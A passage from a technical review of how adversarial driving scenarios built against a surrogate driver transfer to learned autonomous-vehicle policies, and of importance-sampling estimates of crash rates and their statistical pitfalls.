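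The tester can estimate coverage without running the policy in every scene. If the tester runs it in a random 140 of the 700 scenes that the surrogate passed, it should crash in about seven, and multiplying by five gives an estimate of 35 crashes for all 700. The standard error on a count of seven is nearly 40 percent, so the estimate is rough, but it can distinguish a surrogate that misses a quarter of the failures from one that misses most of them.

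Unavoidable crashes inflate coverage as well as the transfer rate. If 60 of the 300 are unavoidable, coverage of the avoidable failures is only 30 out of 65, or 46 percent.

### Four camera-based models

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues) measured transfer between every pair of four end-to-end models: UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. Each takes images from cameras around the car and predicts the car's path over the next three seconds.

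The scenes start as recordings from nuScenes. The program picks one background car and searches for a new path that brings it close to the vehicle under test without touching anything or leaving the road. The search doesn't use a driver model. In an earlier preprint, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the scoring rule, which is the distance between the two cars plus penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The program throws out any scene in which the recorded car's original path would no longer be safe, so every remaining scene has at least one known safe path. A neural renderer then turns the altered scene into video.

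Xu's team used the surrogate afterwards to filter the scenes, keeping those in which it planned a collision at least once. They then ran the other three models on these scenes. Repeating this with each model as the surrogate gave twelve transfer rates, which ranged from 44.7 to 85.1 percent and averaged about 63 percent.

Because the search doesn't depend on the driver model, all four models could have been tested on the same pool of scenes. If so, each of the twelve numbers is also the coverage for the same pair in reverse. Between 15 and 55 percent of one model's failures would then be in scenes that another model passed, even though all four perform the same task with the same cameras.

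These rates probably overstate how much the models have in common. Each 20-second scene provides about 40 plans, and a single bad plan marks the whole scene as a failure. On the main adversarial dataset, an average of 3.95 percent of UniAD's plans led to a collision. If those collisions were scattered at random over the plans, UniAD would fail in about 80 percent of scenes, whichever model had done the filtering. For SparseDrive, with a collision rate of 1.03 percent, the figure would be about a third. Real failures cluster in particular scenes, so the true rates must be lower. *Challenger* does not report each model's failure rate over the unfiltered pool, which is needed to determine how much the filter helped.

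The renderer alone might cause collisions, so Xu's team also ran the original nuScenes scenes through it. UniAD's collision rate was 0.29 percent on the real images, 0.32 percent on the rendered originals, and 3.95 percent on the adversarial scenes. VAD's was 0.37 percent on the rendered originals and 7.05 percent on the adversarial scenes. The altered traffic must be responsible for most of the increase.

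All of this testing is open-loop, which means that the scene does not react to the model and the model does not drive the car. The model plans from a position on the recorded path, the program checks the plan for collisions, and half a second later the model plans again from the next recorded position. A car on the road might replan and avoid some of the collisions that the test counts. It might also drift into danger that the test cannot show, because each new plan starts from a safe position on the recorded path. Xu and colleagues say that the test is no substitute for closed-loop validation.

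One of UniAD's failures suggests why failures might carry over between these models. A car to its right was about to overtake, but UniAD predicted that it would turn right and did not give way. Xu's team think the cause is the training data, in which cars in the right-hand lane usually do turn right. Another network trained on similar recordings could easily learn the same association. When the team reviewed a sample of failures by hand for the 2025 preprint, they found that the model had forecast the other car wrongly in some, while in others the forecast was reasonable but the plan was still unsafe. The IDM does not forecast where a neighbouring car will turn, so it cannot fail by getting that forecast wrong, and a search for its crashes would not target scenes that cause this error.

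### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) used CARLA to test policies trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms DDPG, SAC, TD3 and PPO. In the main comparison, each policy receives only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its forward speed, its turning rate and a signal for a vehicle ahead.

The scenes cover eight kinds of pre-crash situation, such as an unprotected left turn or a car running a red light, with ten routes for each. They come from four generators. Learning-to-collide changes where other road users start, AdvSim alters their paths, Carla Scenario Generator searches a grid of settings for hand-written rules, and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization searches for paths under constraints such as traffic rules. Some of these generators need a driver to attack, so SafeBench trained an SAC policy in ordinary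 scenes to serve as the target. It then ran the finished scenes on all four policies without adapting the scenes to each policy.

The study began with 3,140 scenes and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the four policies crashed. In the kept scenes, SAC crashed 82.9 percent of the time, TD3 78.3 percent and PPO 60.3 percent. These numbers are too high to serve as transfer rates, because the scenes were selected using crashes by the same policies being scored. Suppose four policies each crash in half of all scenes, independently. If we keep only the scenes with two or more crashes, each policy's crash rate rises to about 64 percent, even though the policies share no weakness.

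SafeBench also reports a selection rate, the share of a generator's scenes that the filter kept, as a measure of transferability. It ranged from 60.1 percent for Learning-to-collide to 85.5 percent for Carla Scenario Generator. This isn't a transfer rate either, since it includes scenes that the surrogate passed. In the lane-changing scenes from Carla Scenario Generator, the surrogate crashed 32.2 percent of the time, yet at least two of the four policies crashed in every scene. So in about two thirds of these scenes, the surrogate drove safely while two or more of the policies crashed. A tester who saved only the surrogate's crashes would have lost all of those scenes, even though this was a learned surrogate with the same four inputs as the policies it stood in for.

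The choice of surrogate can also affect which policy looks safest. SAC had the best overall score in ordinary scenes (0.833, where higher is better) but the highest collision rate in adversarial ones. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between ordinary and dangerous driving. But at least some of the adversarial scenes came from a search for ways to crash an SAC policy, and that alone would produce the same pattern. Building a second set of scenes against PPO and checking whether the policies' ranking changes could separate the two explanations.

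*ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) used the same platform and again chose scenes with an SAC surrogate. A language model, GPT-4, first writes a description, such as a car ahead braking suddenly as the vehicle under test approaches. The program splits this into the road layout, the starting positions and the other car's behaviour, and fetches a tested piece of code for each from a library. The assembled script leaves a few numbers open, including the other car's speed and the distance at which it brakes. ChatScene tries 50 sets of values for each script and route. Every ten tries, it narrows the ranges to within one standard deviation of the mean of the values that caused crashes. It then keeps the two worst runs, giving 100 scenes for each of the eight situations.

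Zhang and his co-workers ran these scenes, and scenes from the four older generators, on policies trained with SAC, PPO and TD3. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each policy crashed, averaged over the eight situations.

| Generator | SAC | PPO | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-collide | 64.2 | 36.3 | 74.6 |
| AdvSim | 59.9 | 67.5 | 48.4 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 72.5 | 57.9 | 72.6 |
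| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 81.4 | 31.0 | 75.6 |
| ChatScene | 82.5 | 81.1 | 85.6 |

Adversarial Trajectory Optimization made SAC crash almost as often as ChatScene did, but its scenes made PPO crash less than half as often. At right turns, its scenes made SAC crash 76 percent of the time, TD3 99 percent and PPO 3 percent. A generator's success against the surrogate's own type of policy was a poor predictor of its success against other types.

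ChatScene's scenes transferred with almost no loss. The trigger may be part of the reason, since a car that brakes when the vehicle under test is 10 m away will do so whether that vehicle arrives early or late. After the trigger, the other car follows its script and no longer reacts to the vehicle under test. The five different scripts for each situation may also have helped, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

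ChatScene selected scenes in which the SAC surrogate had crashed, yet an SAC policy crashed in only 82.5 percent of them in the test. Either the test used a different SAC network or the same scene does not always end the same way. Testers should therefore rerun the surrogate in its own crash scenarios to get a baseline. If it repeats only 83 percent of its crashes, a transfer rate of 81 percent is about as high as they could expect.

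The number of scenes can also be misleading. In the vehicle-passing situation, the TD3 policy crashed in exactly 70 percent of the scenes from each of the four older generators. For three of those generators, Zhang and colleagues measured no variation in the other vehicle's path between scenes in this situation. The hundred or so scenes were probably ten routes repeated about ten times each, with TD3 crashing on seven of the routes. Treating them as a hundred independent tests would make the result look much more certain than it is.

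Shared inputs may explain much of the transfer in both studies. The SAC, PPO and TD3 policies receive only four numbers, none of which describes a car beside them, so a car merging from the side can hit any of them. Their failures probably overlap more than those of a camera-based network and a formula-based driver model would.

### An adversary that reacts to the new driver

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes CARS, a system whose adversary responds to the vehicle under test throughout the run. At every step, CARS ranks the surrounding cars by how much of a threat each could pose, and a trained network drives the top-ranked one. The network switches to another car if that car ranks first for five steps in a row, which happened in 12 to 16 percent of runs. Switching helps with transfer because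 the original attacker may not be near a new driver.

The adversary is a diffusion model, a network that refines random noise step by step into a sequence of accelerations and turns. Xiao's group first trained it on recorded traffic, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for approaching and hitting the vehicle under test. During this training, a diffusion planner drove that vehicle. The group then froze the adversary and replaced the planner twice, first with a simpler version of the same design and then with CTG, a diffusion planner with a different architecture.

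The result they report is attribution, which is easy to mistake for a crash rate. For each collision, the program replays the adversary's path exactly and puts a reference driver in place of the vehicle under test. The collision is attributable to the planner if the reference driver avoids it:

$$\text{attribution}=\frac{\text{collisions that the reference driver avoids}}{\text{all collisions}}$$

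The main reference is the Fuzzy Safety Model from UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping. The model follows the planner's path but controls its own speed, with a reaction delay of 0.75 seconds and braking of up to 6 m/s². Attribution was 88.7 percent for the original planner, 87.8 percent for the simpler one and 86.0 percent for CTG.

This fraction excludes runs without a collision. A planner that crashes in 400 of 1,000 runs, with 350 of the crashes attributable, has an attribution of 87.5 percent, and so does one that crashes in eight runs, with seven attributable. The steady figures show that the adversary's collisions remained mostly avoidable when the planner changed, but not how often it produced them.

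Judging by the raw counts, this may have changed a lot. CARS caused 408 collisions with the original planner, of which 362 were attributable. Xiao and colleagues list 158 and 271 attributable collisions for the two replacements, which implies about 180 and 315 collisions in total. They do not say how many runs each planner had. If all three had the same number, the simpler planner crashed less than half as often as the original, while the attributable share of collisions fell by only one percentage point.

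Attribution also depends heavily on the reference driver. The original planner's figure was 79.7 percent with a Japanese model of a careful driver and 97.1 percent with a model based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. None of the three reference drivers can steer, so Xiao's group treat 88.7 percent as a lower bound, because a driver who could also swerve might avoid more collisions. That bound holds only if the adversary's path is fixed. The real adversary reacts, and it might have followed a car that braked or swerved.

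The same check on STRIVE's collisions gave an attribution of 7.3 percent, whereas Rempe and colleagues, using their own escape test, had classed 86.8 percent of their rule-based planner's crashes as avoidable. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the planners and scenes also differed. Still, the choice of test could greatly change a transfer rate calculated after removing unavoidable crashes.

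### From a rule-based surrogate to a learned policy

Challenger, CARS, ChatScene and SafeBench each used a learned driver to filter or select scenarios or as the target of the attack, so their transfer rates are weak evidence about scenarios built against an IDM. The models in Challenger share a type of input and probably much of their training data. The policies in SafeBench and ChatScene use the same four inputs, and the planners in CARS all generate paths by diffusion. An IDM, by contrast, has exact values for the gap and the closing speed, has no training data, and fails mainly when it runs out of room to brake.

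In 2021, Feng and colleagues ran a test built on IDM and MOBIL against a learned driver, but they reported its crash rate and not which of the surrogate's crashes it shared. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* compares the two kinds of driver more directly. It tests a rule-based model that decides whether the gap is big enough to change lanes, and a driver that learned to change lanes by reinforcement learning in ordinary traffic. In most runs with adversarial vehicles, the rule-based driver got stuck behind them and never completed its lane change, while the learned driver crashed. The study attributes the crashes to the learned driver's lack of experience with dangerous traffic. The same kind of pressure led to different failures in the two drivers, though their crash rates don't show which individual scenes would crash both.

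A search that saves only the surrogate's crashes would discard the runs in which the rule-based driver got stuck, and these may be the scenes where the learned policy is in danger. Those runs and near misses would be worth saving too. Counting only crashes can also mislead when testing the learned policy, because a policy that stops in the road would be recorded as a success. When ChatScene trained its SAC policy further on adversarial scenes, the policy's crash rate on held-out routes fell from 55.9 to 4.3 percent, but long training tended to teach it to stop. ChatScene therefore had to reject versions that completed less than 30 percent of the route.

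A careful surrogate can also find only a limited share of the policy's failures. The transfer rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so by the formula above coverage cannot exceed $P(S)/P(L)$. If a rule-based driver crashes in 5 percent of the scenes in a pool and a learned policy in 40 percent, the rule-based driver's crashes can include at most an eighth of the policy's failures, even if every crash transfers. Making the surrogate brake less hard raises this limit, though the transfer rate will probably fall. No braking limit will make an IDM misjudge a car in the right-hand lane as UniAD did, so the tester will miss some of the policy's failures without also running the policy in scenes that the surrogate passed.

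## Estimating the crash rate and judging the surrogate by it

A transfer rate describes only the scenarios that the search picked for their danger. It is not a crash rate for ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how often each scenario would occur on the road. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, raise this objection to worst-case testing, which looks for the most challenging scenario a vehicle could face. They argue that without the scenario's probability, the result gives too little information about real risk and may not be the fairest way to compare two designs. The crash counts from STRIVE, KING and ChatScene have the same limitation. A NADE avoids it because the program records importance weights.

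### Weighting each crash

Let $p$ be the naturalistic distribution of scenarios, as before, and $q$ the distribution from which the NADE draws them. The crash rate in natural traffic is a sum over all scenarios, and multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ leaves it unchanged:

$$\mu=\sum_x \mathbb{I}_F(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x \mathbb{I}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbb{I}_F(X)\,w(X)\right],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

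The last expression is an average over scenarios drawn from $q$, so the tester can estimate it from NADE tests:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}_F(X_i)\,w(X_i),\qquad X_i\sim q$$

Each crash adds its importance weight $w$ to the total, where an ordinary count would add 1. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

The method works only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every scenario that can occur naturally and ends in a crash. The natural share $\varepsilon$ guarantees this in a NADE, since every manoeuvre keeps at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its natural probability. Feng and colleagues conclude that the estimate is unbiased whatever surrogate the tester used. That is, its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the crash rate in the NDE. But a poor surrogate makes single estimates noisier, and a test of limited length can settle on a wrong value.

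The probability of a whole scenario is a product with one factor for each manoeuvre. Manoeuvres that the NADE leaves alone have the same factor in $p$ and in $q$, so they cancel. The decisions of the vehicle under test cancel too, because the policy responds to a given traffic situation in the same way in both environments. The tester can therefore calculate the weight without any access to the network. What remains is a product over the critical moments, when the program has chosen a background vehicle $c$ and may alter its manoeuvre:

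$$w=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_c(k)\mid s(k))}{q(u_c(k)\mid s(k))}=\prod_k\frac{1}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\,M_k/C_k}$$

Here $M_k$ is the challenge of the manoeuvre the vehicle made and $C_k$ is the vehicle's total criticality at that moment. The second form follows from the sampling formula for the NADE. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, the factor for the cut-in in the earlier table is 0.003. Keeping the lane had a challenge of zero, so its factor is $1/\varepsilon$, or 2. If the vehicle kept its lane at one such moment, then cut in at the next and caused a crash, that crash would count as 2 × 0.003 = 0.006 of a crash.

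Altering only a few manoeuvres limits how much the weights vary. If each altered manoeuvre multiplied the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance (made-up numbers), the average weight would stay at 1, but the average squared weight, which determines how noisy the estimate is, would grow by a factor of 1.25 with each alteration. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, vehicles near their learned driver made about 87 manoeuvres per test. Altering all of them would raise the average squared weight to about 270 million, while altering two would raise it to 1.6. The NADE altered between one and two per test on average.

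Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this. The variance of ordinary importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, whereas in a NADE only the altered manoeuvres contribute to that growth. A second term in their formula covers the crash risk that depends on the rest of the traffic. The proof assumes that the altered manoeuvres are independent of everything else, which is a simplification because drivers react to one another.

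### Deciding when to stop

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single weighted result $\mathbb{I}_F(X)\,w(X)$. After $n$ tests, half the width of the confidence interval is $z\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $z$ is 1.645 for 90 percent confidence. Dividing by the crash rate gives the relative half-width, and requiring it to be no more than a threshold $\beta$ gives the number of tests:

$$\frac{z\,\sigma}{\mu\sqrt n}\le\beta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{z^2}{\beta^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

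In natural traffic every weight is 1, so $\sigma^2=\mu(1-\mu)$ and the last factor becomes $(1-\mu)/\mu$. Zhao and colleagues derive this formula for plain simulation. Under it, the number of tests grows without limit as crashes become rarer.

The tester does not know $\mu$ or $\sigma$ in advance and must estimate both during testing. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) describes the procedure for a car following a leader whose accelerations the program has biased towards danger. After every test, the program updates the estimated crash rate and its relative half-width, and stops once the half-width falls below the threshold. Feng and colleagues use a similar rule with a threshold of 0.3.

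When crashes are a small share of the tests, the relative half-width depends almost entirely on the weights of the crashes seen so far:

$$\text{relative half-width}\approx z\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}}{\sum w_i}$$

With equal weights, the half-width is $z/\sqrt m$ after $m$ crashes, so a tester in natural traffic needs 31 crashes to bring it down to 0.30. Unequal weights increase the number of crashes needed. Suppose the tester has recorded 31 crashes of equal weight, and the next crash weighs as much as all of them together. The estimated total doubles, the half-width rises to 0.84, and the tester needs about 120 more crashes of the original weight to bring it back to 0.30.

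The best possible NADE would draw only scenarios in which the policy crashes, each in proportion to its natural probability. Every test would then end in a crash with weight exactly $\mu$, so the variance would be zero and one test would be enough. Building this NADE would require knowing all of the policy's crashes beforehand. The surrogate provides a guess at them, and the number of tests needed measures how far the resulting $q$ is from this ideal.

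### Two drivers on one highway

Feng and colleagues call their rule-based vehicle AV-I and their learned one AV-II. AV-I uses the surrogate's two formulas but with other settings, which Feng and colleagues list in their supplement:

| Setting | Surrogate | AV-I |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Desired speed | 35 m/s | 33.3 m/s |
| Standstill gap | 5 m | 2 m |
| Time gap | 1.5 s | 1.2 s |
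| Comfortable braking | 4 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| Politeness | 0.1 | 0 |

AV-I closely resembles the surrogate but is not identical to it. When both the follower and the car ahead travel at 30 m/s, the surrogate's desired gap is 50 m and AV-I's is 38 m. The surrogate's lane changes are also random, with a probability that rises from almost zero when there is no gain to 0.9 when the gain is 1 m/s² or more.

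AV-II is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the network estimates the long-run reward of each action. It receives the exact speed, position and lane of every vehicle within 120 m and picks from the same 33 manoeuvres as the background vehicles. Its reward rose with speed, from −1 at 20 m/s to 1 at 40 m/s. A separate check predicts the surrounding traffic one step ahead and rules out any manoeuvre that would cause an immediate crash. AV-II is a learned policy, but its perfect perception and simple safety filter make it a much easier case than a network that works from camera images.

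Each test ran for 400 metres (0.249 miles) unless a crash ended it early. The table's crash rates per test and counts from the formula are calculated from the published mileages.

| | AV-I | AV-II |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 5.13 × 10⁵ | 1.54 × 10⁶ |
| Crashes per test | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tests needed in the NDE | 4.39 × 10⁷ | 1.41 × 10⁸ |
| NDE tests according to the formula | 6.2 × 10⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
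| Tests needed in the NADE | 8.74 × 10⁴ | 2.32 × 10⁴ |
| Speed-up | about 500 | about 6,000 |

With a margin of 30 percent on each crash rate, the two intervals do not overlap, so AV-II was clearly the safer vehicle in this simulation. AV-I is harder to rank against human drivers because its mileage between crashes is 7 percent above the human benchmark of 479,000 miles, well inside the margin. Feng and colleagues describe its safety only as similar to a human driver's.

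The formula for the NDE, $n\approx(1.645/0.3)^2/p$, where $p$ is the crash rate per test and the first factor is about 30, gives the right order of magnitude. The published counts are lower than the formula's results by 29 percent for AV-I and 24 percent for AV-II. At the published crash rates, those counts would contain only about 21 and 23 crashes, which corresponds to a half-width of about 0.35. Chance could account for part of the gap, since the wait for a 31st crash varies by about 18 percent between runs, but it is a less plausible explanation because both counts fall short. The mileages may also come from longer runs than the counts do. The discrepancy matters little for a speed-up of several hundred or several thousand times.

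In the NADE, AV-II crashed in 4.6 percent of its tests, or about once every 5.4 miles. Its natural rate is one crash in 1.54 million miles, so the average weight of a crash must be

$$\frac{1.6\times10^{-7}}{0.046}\approx3.5\times10^{-6}$$

Anyone who took the 4.6 percent for a crash rate would overstate the danger about 285,000 times.

The weights were also very uneven. At a crash rate of 4.6 percent, 23,200 tests contain roughly 1,070 crashes. With equal weights, about 30 crashes would have met the stopping rule, and 650 tests would have been enough. The other 22,500 tests were needed because a few crashes had large weights and many had small ones.

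### Natural share and repeated runs

Feng and colleagues repeated the NADE tests ten times for each of three values of $\varepsilon$ and averaged the number of tests needed. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 gives the NDE itself.

| Vehicle | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 (NDE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-I | 1.85 × 10⁵ | 1.52 × 10⁵ | 1.14 × 10⁵ | 4.39 × 10⁷ |
| AV-II | 9.40 × 10³ | 2.27 × 10³ | 6.01 × 10³ | 1.41 × 10⁸ |

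On 500 processor cores, the NDE tests took 19 hours for AV-I and 65 hours for AV-II. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, the NADE tests took 197 seconds for AV-I and 11 seconds for AV-II.

These averages do not match the single-run result for AV-II. That run needed 23,200 tests, while the averages range from 2,270 to 9,400, so it needed 2.5 to 10 times the average number, depending on which $\varepsilon$ it used. A misprint in the table seems unlikely, because the computing time per test is about 1.8 milliseconds in all six NADE entries. AV-I's single run needed fewer tests than all three of its averages.

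Uneven weights are the most likely cause. A run that samples a crash with a very large weight has to continue long afterwards, while a run that samples none stops early. The early result may be inaccurate, because both the estimated crash rate and its apparent spread may be too low until the first such crash is sampled. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) warns more generally that importance sampling may be inaccurate when the number of tests is strictly limited. It would be prudent to repeat the whole test several times and publish the spread as well as the average, which Feng and colleagues do not do for their ten runs.

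This caution applies to the "6,000 times" speed-up for AV-II. The ten-run averages give a speed-up of about 23,000 at $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 and 62,000 at $\varepsilon$ = 0.3. For AV-I, they give 385 at $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, compared with 500 from its single run. AV-II has the larger speed-up either way, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

If the surrogate's danger estimates were perfect, the smallest $\varepsilon$ in the table would need the fewest tests. For AV-I, however, the number of tests fell steadily as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The estimates must therefore have been wrong enough to affect the number of tests, even though AV-I shares the surrogate's formulas. AV-II needed the fewest tests at 0.3, but with ten runs and no published spread, the differences between its three averages could be partly luck.

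### What the results reveal about the surrogate

Tests built on the surrogate sped up evaluation more for AV-II, the safer and more aggressive of the two drivers, even though AV-II did not resemble the surrogate. A surrogate evidently does not need to share a policy's design to speed up its evaluation, at least when the policy has exact inputs and a safety filter. This result does not show that the surrogate predicted AV-II better than AV-I, because the four numbers in the study that might seem to measure the surrogate's accuracy all depend on other factors as well.

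The raw crash rate is the easiest measure to misread. AV-II's rate of 4.6 percent shows that the altered traffic was dangerous to a driver it was not designed for. But a reckless policy would crash often under almost any surrogate, and so would a good policy in traffic full of unavoidable collisions. A lower $\varepsilon$ will usually raise the rate too. The published raw rate is for AV-II alone, so there is nothing to compare it with. It is also not a transfer rate, because the surrogate never drove the same tests.

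A tester could learn more from the raw crashes by comparing them with the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate is accurate, manoeuvres with a challenge of about 0.2 should lead to a crash about one time in five. The tester would have to correct for any manoeuvres the NADE altered later in the same test. A policy has a weakness that the surrogate lacks if it crashes far more often than predicted after manoeuvres rated nearly harmless.

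The weighted crash rate is a property of the vehicle and should be the same for any surrogate, given enough tests. Agreement between the NADE and the NDE therefore confirms that the program calculated the weights correctly and that the test was long enough, but it is poor evidence that the surrogate resembled the policy. The comparison is also imprecise, because two independent estimates with margins of 30 percent can easily differ by 40 percent by chance. Outside a research study, the tester will seldom have an NDE result to compare with.

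The number of tests comes closest to measuring the surrogate, since it depends on how well $q$ matches the policy's own crashes. The speed-up is a worse guide than the count itself, because it divides by the NADE count a number that grows as the vehicle gets safer. AV-II's speed-up was 12 times AV-I's in the single runs. A factor of 3.2 comes from the NDE, where AV-II needed more tests simply because it crashed less often. Only the remaining factor of 3.8 comes from the NADE. (With the ten-run averages at $\varepsilon$ = 0.5, that factor is 19.)

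Even the NADE counts reflect several causes. Feng and colleagues name two sources of error in the manoeuvre challenge: the surrogate may respond differently from the vehicle under test, and the calculation simplifies what happens over the following seconds. The second error would remain if the surrogate were an exact copy of the vehicle. The counts also depend on the kinds of crashes a policy has. If a policy has one common weakness that the surrogate happens to rate as dangerous, its crashes will have similar weights and its test will finish quickly. A policy that resembles the surrogate more closely overall could take longer if its crashes are scattered over many situations, some of them rated as safe. Either pattern could explain the difference between AV-II and AV-I, but the published totals are not enough to tell which one does.

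A cleaner experiment would keep the vehicle fixed and change the surrogate. The crash rate would then stay the same, so any consistent difference in the number of tests would come from the sampling. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) makes a similar comparison, but it varies how the sampling distribution is fitted rather than the driver model. Estimating the chance of a crash in a single lane change took 7,840 samples on average with one distribution and 12,320 with the other, and both gave similar estimates in the long run. For AV-II, the experiment would run the NADE at least ten times with each of three surrogates, using the same $\varepsilon$ throughout: the original, an IDM that brakes less hard, and an earlier version of the network.

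Feng and colleagues also compared the rates of five types of collision: AV-II hits a background vehicle from behind, a background vehicle hits AV-II from behind, AV-II sideswipes another vehicle while changing lanes, another vehicle sideswipes AV-II while changing lanes, or both change lanes and collide. After weighting, the rate of each type in the NADE matched the rate in the NDE within the precision of the test. The agreement in the total crash rate therefore did not result from overcounting one type and undercounting another.

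The check is probably weak for the rarer crash types. Estimating a crash rate to a relative half-width of 0.3 takes about 30 crashes, and the NDE run for AV-II was long enough for only 20 to 30 across all types. Measuring five equally common types that precisely would take about 150 crashes, and so a run five times as long. The types are also broad. Feng and colleagues point out that AV-II can hit another car from behind after that car cuts in recklessly, so the same type covers both that crash and a simple failure to brake.

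As with the total, a match between weighted crash types shows that the correction works, whatever the surrogate. To judge the surrogate, the tester should compare each type's share of the raw crashes with its share after weighting. Suppose that sideswipes caused by the policy's own lane changes made up 2 percent of the raw crashes and 30 percent of the weighted rate. Those sideswipes would have an average weight about 20 times that of the other crashes, so the NADE was producing them far less often than their share of the weighted rate warranted. A surrogate that rarely changes lanes in the same situations would have this effect, and the tester would know which part of it to correct.

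## When the surrogate misses the policy's failures

The crash rate estimated with a NADE is correct on average for any surrogate, but a tester runs the test only once or a few times. If the surrogate avoids crashing in some situations where the policy crashes, nearly every run of the test can produce the same wrong estimate with a narrow confidence interval.

### Two groups of crashes

Suppose a learned policy crashes in two regions of the scenario space. In region A, another car cuts in sharply, and the surrogate crashes there too. In region B, the policy swerves away from an ordinary closing gap and hits a car beside it. The surrogate would brake gently in its lane, so the traffic in region B appears harmless when tested on the surrogate.

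| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural probability per test | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Probability in the NADE | 10⁻² | at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Weight of one crash | 10⁻⁵ | at least 1 |
| Crashes expected in 10⁵ tests | 1,000 | at most 0.03 |

The true crash rate is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per test. After 100,000 tests, the tester has found about 1,000 crashes in region A and almost certainly none in region B. The crashes' weights add up to 0.01, so the estimate is 10⁻⁷, a quarter of the true rate. Because the weights are equal, the relative half-width is 1.645/√1000, or about 0.05. A tester using the usual threshold of 0.3 would have stopped after about 3,000 tests and 30 crashes.

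If region B keeps its full natural probability, about three runs in a hundred will include a crash there, with a weight of 1. That one crash raises the total from 0.01 to 1.01 and the estimate about a hundredfold, to 25 times the true rate. The average over all runs is 10⁻⁷ + 0.03 × 10⁻⁵ = 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is the true rate, but no single run gives an estimate close to it. The relative half-width jumps to about 1.6 in the runs with a crash in region B, but in the other 97% it does not reveal the problem. A tester who discards the high-weight crash as an outlier loses the only evidence of the risk in region B, which is about three quarters of the overall risk.

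Measuring the combined rate to a relative half-width of 0.3 would take about 56 million tests in this NADE, compared with 75 million in natural traffic. The surrogate therefore reduces the number of tests needed by about a quarter. Stopping early, at 3,000 tests, makes the reduction look 25,000-fold.

### Weights that multiply

A NADE can also make region B rarer than it is in natural traffic. Each zero-challenge manoeuvre at a critical moment multiplies the test's weight by $1/\varepsilon$. A crash in region B that follows $k$ such manoeuvres has weight $\varepsilon^{-k}$, so the tester has to wait $\varepsilon^{-k}$ times longer for it than in natural traffic.

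| Critical moments before the crash | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, ε = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| Weight, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10⁶ |
| Tests per crash in B, ε = 0.5 | 3.3 × 10⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁸ |
| Tests per crash in B, ε = 0.1 | 3.3 × 10⁶ | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹² |

The highway tests by Feng and colleagues altered only one or two manoeuvres each, so the penalty there is small. Simulations with shorter time steps have more critical moments. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) simulated overtaking in steps of 0.1 seconds, and its tests most often had six controlled steps. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022), which reported an earlier and simpler version of the experiment,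 set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. With six controlled steps at that setting, a crash in region B would be a million times rarer in testing than in natural traffic if the surrogate alone guided the sampling. Both studies used three surrogates, which limits the penalty.

A bad surrogate can therefore be worse than none. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and two critical moments before each crash in region B, an estimate with a relative half-width of 0.3 would take about 5.6 billion tests, 75 times as many as testing in natural traffic would take. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, likewise warn that for engineering models in general, a poorly chosen sampling distribution can make the variance exceed that of plain simulation.

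### A lower limit on the variance

The number of tests depends on how far the sampling distribution $q$ lies from the ideal one, $q^*(x)=\mathbb{I}_F(x)\,p(x)/\mu$, which draws only the policy's own crashes. A standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{q^*}\left[\log\frac{q^*(X)}{q(X)}\right]$$

This is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when $q$ seldom produces scenarios that $q^*$ produces often. The variance $\sigma^2$ of a single weighted result has a lower limit, which Feng and colleagues take from earlier work on importance sampling:

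$$\sigma^2\ge\mu^2\left\{\exp\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^*\,\|\,q)\right]-1\right\}$$

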